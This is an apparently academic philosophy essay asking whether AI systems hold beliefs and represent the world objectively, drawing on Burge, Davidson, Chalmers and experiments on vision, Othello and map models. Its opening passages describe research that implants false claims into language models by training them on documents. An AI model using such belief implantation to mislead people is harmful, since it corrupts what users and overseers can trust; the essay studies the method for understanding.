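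Suppose the documents contain the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. A model that has learned only a sentence will repeat it when someone asks about the law, but a model that believes the law should also calculate that doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth, instead of the correct quarter, and should adjust its estimates about satellites to match. Davidson's holism requires these connections with other beliefs, and making them takes the kind of inference that Burge treats as the mark of propositional thought.

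Telling a model the claim in a prompt, or editing a small part of its weights, did not implant the claim deeply. Training on the documents often did, and the implanted claim then behaved much like the model's other knowledge in all three respects. This is the best evidence so far that some of a model's stored information works like beliefs, because the researchers put the information in and could follow its effects. It does not show that the model grasps the idea of being wrong, or that its words are connected to the world as Davidson required.

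The method worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. Models trained on such claims stated them but gave them up more easily under pressure, and the probes could distinguish them from what the models had already learned. Anyone who took these statements at face value would have credited the models with beliefs they held weakly, if at all. But the models' resistance to these claims counts in favour of their having beliefs, since a connected set of beliefs should be slow to absorb a claim that conflicts with many of them.

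## Whether artificial systems represent the world objectively

A language model can store connected information about gravity even though it has never detected a falling object through a sensor. It is not obvious why that information counts as being about falling objects. For animals, Burge's answer begins with perception. He developed his conditions for perception with animals in mind, so anyone who applies them to machines has to separate what he thinks perception is from what merely happens to be true of bees and people.

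### Which conditions Burge regards as essential

Some of Burge's conditions are constitutive, so that nothing could perceive without meeting them. Others come from the animals that biologists have studied.

| Condition | Its standing in Burge's account |
|---|---|
| Explaining the state requires mentioning its accuracy | Constitutive |
| The state owes its content to relations with an environment | Constitutive |
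| The state belongs to the whole individual | Constitutive |
| The system has constancies | Mainly a conjecture about existing perceptual systems |
| The individual has biological needs | A fact about animals that narrows down what their percepts are about |

Burge writes that a representational state has veridicality conditions "as an aspect of its nature", and this would hold for a machine as much as for a bee. In the conversation between Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, he lists three kinds of relation that can give a state its content. The first is causal relations to physical things, through the individual's own learning or the evolution of its species. The second is communication with other people on whom the individual relies. The third, for logic and mathematics, is success in representing the subject matter itself. A machine has no ancestors, but it can have a history of learning, and a language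 model interacts extensively with people who use language.

Constancies are harder to use as a test, because Burge already counts a perceptual constancy as a capacity to represent. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, Burge leans towards thinking that a capacity without any constancy could not be perceptual, but he bases this on how scientists explain the senses rather than on the meaning of a word.

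Adams and Maher read Burge as holding that a perceptual state must have an evolved function of indicating something. Taken literally, this condition would rule out perception in any machine, however good its vision. But since Burge lets individual learning determine what a state represents, evolution is more plausibly how animals got their functions than part of what perception is. He calls the link with animals' needs "a very generic constraint".

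Being a computer does not disqualify a system either. Burge describes perceptual processing as computation, but he denies that percepts have anything like spelling, a form that one could identify apart from their content. Engineers can describe every state of a computer as a number without saying what it represents, but neuroscientists can describe the firing of a cell in the same way, so the possibility of such a description does not distinguish machines from brains.

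### Constant answers from changing inputs

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and switches the heating off. If sunlight warms the strip, the heating stays off even when the room is cold. The strip's temperature fully explains this.

Suppose the thermostat also has a light sensor and subtracts 0.01 degrees from the strip's temperature for each unit of light. In the shade, the strip is at 20 degrees and the estimate is 20. In the sun, the strip is at 24 degrees and the light sensor reads 400, so the estimate is 24 − (0.01 × 400) = 20. The thermostat gives the same estimate for the same room from different stimulation, which looks very like a perceptual constancy. A bright lamp that gives off no heat would produce something like an illusion, because the strip would stay at 20 degrees while the estimate fell to 16, and the room would get too hot.

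Burge accepts that non-perceptual systems also tolerate variation. He says an exact general account of how they differ from perceptual systems would be an interesting project, but he does not attempt one. For animals, he can leave the decision to vision science. Nobody has a comparable science of thermostats, so the lack of an account matters more here. He does have one firm reason to exclude the thermostat, because a perception singles out a particular thing and characterises it, while a thermostat produces one number without singling out anything.

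Artificial systems with cameras are better candidates for representing the world objectively. Adams and Maher recall that biologists once thought they could explain a frog's feeding almost entirely by certain cells in its eye, which respond to small dark spots on the retina. Later experimenters varied the size and distance of objects separately and found that frogs respond to an object's real size. Researchers have tested artificial vision in much the same way.

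Early results for shape were poor. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues rendered familiar objects in unusual poses. Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, gave the right label in only about 3% of possible poses, and could label a school bus on its side a snowplough. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the outline about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22% of the time. A much larger network that Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues described in 2023 did so 87% of the time.

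However, these tests measure naming, and Burge thinks that seeing something as a school bus takes more than perception. A network could represent an object's shape correctly but still misname it. Colour is a clearer case. In 2022, Alban Flachot and colleagues trained networks to identify 1,600 surface colours in computer-generated scenes under hundreds of natural lights. The networks did well under new lights but did worse as the researchers removed other objects and cues from the scene, as one would expect if they were using the surroundings to correct for the lighting.

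Tom van Dijk and Guido de Croon studied four networks that estimate depth from a single photograph of a road. They pasted cars into the pictures and varied their size and position separately. The networks used a car's vertical position in the picture to estimate its distance and ignored its apparent size. This works on a flat road. If *h* is the height of the camera and α is the angle between the horizon and the point where the car meets the road, the distance is *h*/tan α. With the camera 1.5 m up and an angle of 2.86 degrees, the car is 30 m away. If braking tips the camera down by half a degree, the car appears half a degree higher in the picture, and a network that assumes the camera is level will use 2.36 degrees and put the car 36 m away. The real networks corrected for part of the tilt, but small tilts still disturbed their estimates.

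To explain this error, engineers have to say what distance the network assigned to the obstacle, which assumptions about roads and cameras its estimate depended on, and when those assumptions fail. Vision scientists explain Gelb's black paper in the same way. If accuracy is essential to their explanation, it is hard to see why it would be just a way of talking when engineers use it. A driverless car also keeps a separate record of each obstacle. It might record a cyclist 30 m ahead who is moving left, and it can keep that record while a van hides the cyclist. These records have roughly the structure Burge finds in perception.

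Better instruments can weaken the case that a machine represents the world objectively. Many driverless cars carry lidar, which times the reflection of a laser pulse. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 m, and the obstacle is 30 m away. This leaves very little ambiguity about distance, so in that respect a car with lidar may be more like a water pump with a good gauge than a car that has only a camera. The car still has to work out which reflections come from the same body, and that problem is as ambiguous with lidar as it is with vision.

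Many current language models accept images as well as text. Testing whether such a model has perceptual constancies would require varying only the light or viewpoint, so correctly describing a picture does not show that it has them.

Imperfect constancy is no reason to deny that a system perceives. Adams and Maher point out that healthy animals show "under-constancy", in which a percept falls between what reaches the senses and what is there. But a cup on a table never causes the input of a text-only model, so the model has no varying stimulation from the cup to correct.

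### Boards, maps and orbits inside language models

Text may still let a model represent things it never senses. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published an experiment with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, without the rules or any image of a board. The trained model proposed an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries. Small programs could identify the disc on each square from the model's activations, with an error rate of about 2%. When the researchers altered those activations to flip a disc, the model proposed moves that fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

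*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes a statistical encoding, which compresses patterns in data, from a state that a system uses according to what the state is about. The altered Othello boards are good evidence of the second, since those positions never occurred in the training data. But a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, so the model had no ambiguity to resolve, and its internal board is more like the ant's running total than a percept.

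The results for real places are less clear. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 the names of tens of thousands of places, and a simple weighted sum of its activations recovered about nine tenths of the variation in their latitude and longitude. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that such maps can be less accurate than they seem. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Nearly every turn the models proposed was possible, but the street map that best fitted their answers contained streets that do not exist, and closing 1% of the real streets cut the success rate from nearly 100% to 67%. In 2025 Vafa and others trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces, its answers fitted no sensible law of gravity, and the law that fitted best changed with the sample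 of solar systems.

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing models. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models become more alike as they improve because they are all approximating the same reality. They compared how similar different models treat the same pairs of inputs as being. If a vision model places a photograph of an apple closer to one of a pear than to one of a lorry, and a language model does the same with captions, the two are to that extent aligned. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that alignment does not settle what the models' states represent. If horses in poor light regularly set off the same state as dogs, we cannot tell from alignment whether that state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs-or-dim-horses and is always right. They also report a finding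 by Gröger and colleagues that larger models offer more chances for accidental alignment. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the effect disappeared and only more local similarities remained.

In the lecture, Burge makes two claims about path integration that bear on these results. The first is that a match in structure between an animal's internal states and space does not make those states accurate or inaccurate. The second is that computation cannot add any reference to space that the input lacked. Applied to Llama 2, the first claim means that a map of the world in its activations might be a map only for the researchers who read it. The second would rule out a representation of space only if the model's input had no reference to space. Burge allows that when perceptions with spatial content feed path integration, the whole system represents space. The sentence "Lima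 is on the coast of Peru" also has spatial content, though it got that content from the people who use it. Whether a model represents space therefore depends more on whether it can take over such content than on how good its map is.

### Whose states, and whose purposes

Burge requires that a percept belong to the whole individual and guide what it does. Robots from around 1990 show how a machine can fail to meet this requirement. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, discusses the machines of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted to do without a central model of the world. His robot Allen had separate layers of control for avoiding things, wandering and exploring distant places, and treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away. A later robot, Toto, built a simple map as it wandered and tracked its position on it.

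Burge explains how a moth steers by light much as Brooks describes Allen, using only differences in stimulation. He also thinks that an individual's actions must come from its central capacities, which Brooks deliberately left out of Allen. In a modern driverless car, one planning system combines camera data, maps and records of obstacles, then steers and brakes the car. If the car brakes for a cyclist, it is natural to say that the car, rather than its camera, detected the cyclist.

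It is unclear what counts as the whole system in the case of a language model. The same network can serve thousands of conversations at once, and what it computes in one does not guide its responses in another. A program around the network may add a memory and tools. The best candidate is probably the network together with one conversation and the tools available in it, but Burge's account gives little help in choosing because it starts from organisms that eat and flee.

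None of these machines needs anything for itself. Müller mentions a "Weather Rock" that hangs beside a sign explaining that when the rock is wet, it is raining. Unlike the rock, a thermometer has the function of showing the temperature, but people gave it that function, and Müller asks whether it represents the temperature in its own right or only for its makers.

Adams and Maher suggest that a system answers to a standard of its own only if it can change its behaviour when it falls short. Someone may say that a window should be shut, but that standard is not the window's own, because the window cannot shut itself. They argue that even an animal's constancy mechanisms, taken by themselves, fail this test. An ordinary thermostat also fails, because someone else has to recalibrate it. But a car that checks its camera's distances against its lidar and adjusts the camera would pass, and so would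 a thermostat that recalibrated itself. Machines can pass the test too easily for Adams and Maher to rely on it as heavily as they do.

Burge has less reason than Millikan to care that a car has no wants, because he does not treat accuracy as a kind of usefulness. An animal's needs help determine what its percepts represent, and the task of driving can play the same role for a car, since its success depends on what happens on the road. A language model's original task, by contrast, was to predict words.

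### Must content have a history?

Davidson's swamp creature has become the standard test for theories that base content on history. Landau and Keren explain that, because no selection shaped the creature's states, Millikan's theory implies they are about nothing, even though the creature would dodge a falling branch as well as Davidson would. Burge's requirement of a history seems to have the same consequence. Those who find this consequence absurd conclude that present organisation is enough for content, in which case a machine's origins are irrelevant.

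The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a middle position. He accepts that the creature has no settled content when it first appears, but thinks it begins to acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and feedback stabilises the behaviour that succeeds. On this view, learning or design can give a system's internal states content, as evolution did for animals. Landau and Keren think language models could represent the world in this way.

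How far training gets artificial systems toward representing the world depends on what counts as success. Engineers can train a car's vision network on distances that lidar has measured, so its errors are corrected against the actual road. Training keeps the network's states because they match real distances, and on Shea's view they are about distances. A model that learns by writing programs and running them is likewise corrected by the results. But a model that only predicts text is corrected only by text. Suppose two models train on identical accounts of a city, but travellers wrote one set and a novelist invented the other. Both models would receive the same corrections and end up with the same parameters. If only the first model's states are about a real city, training cannot explain the difference. Burge's arthritis case has the same structure, with two thinkers who are alike internally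 but differ in the people around them.

Wu doubts that any current theory, including Millikan's kind, can explain how representation starts, because Wu thinks each one at some point uses ideas that apply only to systems that already represent. Wu reads Burge's theory as beginning with senses that are ready to form percepts. That is not quite fair to Burge, who starts from registration, which represents nothing, though he says more about how to recognise perception than about how it first arose. The complaint also does not clearly apply to the car. The training procedure subtracts the network's estimate from the measured distance and adjusts the network to shrink the difference, and this works even if nothing in the network represents anything.

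Frances Egan raises a more serious worry for anyone who hopes to combine Shea's account with Burge's. She objects that contents explain nothing on Shea's account, an objection he takes up in his reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*. If she were right, Shea's contents would fail the test that Burge thinks essential, for animals as well as machines.

### Thinking without senses

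Many researchers believe that words mean nothing to a system that cannot perceive or act. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that a symbol such as "red" must be grounded in seeing red. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would not know how to answer if one of the people wrote that a bear was attacking and asked what to do with some sticks. Current language models answer such questions easily because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. The argument's prediction about behaviour has failed, leaving only its claim that the answers would not be about bears.

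Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the principle that anything that thinks must have been able to sense at some time. He defines sensing broadly, to include any input from outside, any sensory experience and any picture-like format, which makes the principle easier to satisfy and so harder to refute. His counterexample is a "pure thinker" that has never had any of these. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless something shows otherwise.

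The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a precursor of the pure thinker, a floating man who comes into existence in empty air, sees and feels nothing, and still knows that he exists. As Chalmers notes, the floating man has senses but cannot use them. Frege came closer to the idea of a pure thinker in 1918, when he wondered whether something could lead us to thoughts without help from sense impressions.

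Chalmers then considers whether pure thinkers might be impossible. Some psychologists hold that every concept has a sensory basis. The evidence for this is good for "red" but much weaker for "two", and none of it concerns beings unlike us. Putnam and Burge showed that some thoughts depend on the environment, but not that all do. Burge seems to agree with Chalmers here, since he says in the interview that mathematical beliefs depend mainly on getting mathematics right, not on contact with physical things.

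Davidson would reply that a thinker who shares no causes with anyone else has no thoughts, so Chalmers's starting point begs the question. It does, but Davidson never proved that thinkers must share causes with others. Chalmers seems to be right about arithmetic. His case is much weaker for thoughts about water or Lima, and he does not claim that language models think, only that a lack of senses would not prove that they don't. The objection that models lack senses does not apply to those that process images or control a robot, if cameras count as senses.

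### Borrowing reference from other speakers

People often talk about things they have never perceived. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. Saul Kripke described how a name passes from speaker to speaker, so that someone who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him. Burge's second kind of relation, reliance on other people, covers the same cases. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue on these grounds that a language model's words can refer too, because the text it learned from connects it with speakers, and through them with elms.

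This explains how the two models of the city differ, since the chain behind one leads back to real streets and the chain behind the other leads back to a novelist. It also explains why a model that puts Lima in Chile is wrong about Lima, rather than describing an invented city of the same name.

But a photocopier also stands at the end of such a chain, and it doesn't refer to anything. Something has to distinguish taking up a word from passing it on. For Kripke it was the intention to use the name for whatever the previous speaker meant, but whether models have intentions is disputed. A weaker condition might be enough. A model connects "elm" with thousands of other words, draws conclusions from sentences about elms and changes its answers when someone corrects it, and a photocopier does none of this. We rely in large part on these abilities when we judge that a child has learned a word.

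A second objection is that people who borrow the reference of some words from others also perceive things for themselves. Putnam had seen plenty of trees and knew roughly what an elm was. Helen Keller was deaf and blind from early childhood, but Chalmers points out that she still had touch, smell, taste and the feeling of her own body. A model that has only text has borrowed the reference of every word it uses. It is not clear why that should matter if each chain of borrowing ends with someone who has seen the thing, and nobody has said how many words a speaker must ground for herself before she may borrow the rest. Still, every case that makes borrowing plausible involves a borrower who perceives something.

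If a text-only model refers to Lima, it does so without perceiving anything. Burge's account allows this because he does not require each concept to come from the thinker's own senses, although he holds that much of our mental life depends on perception. A model with a camera is better placed because it can have two independent connections with the same object and use one to correct the other. For example, a user might write that the left-hand cup is empty when the picture shows a grape under it.
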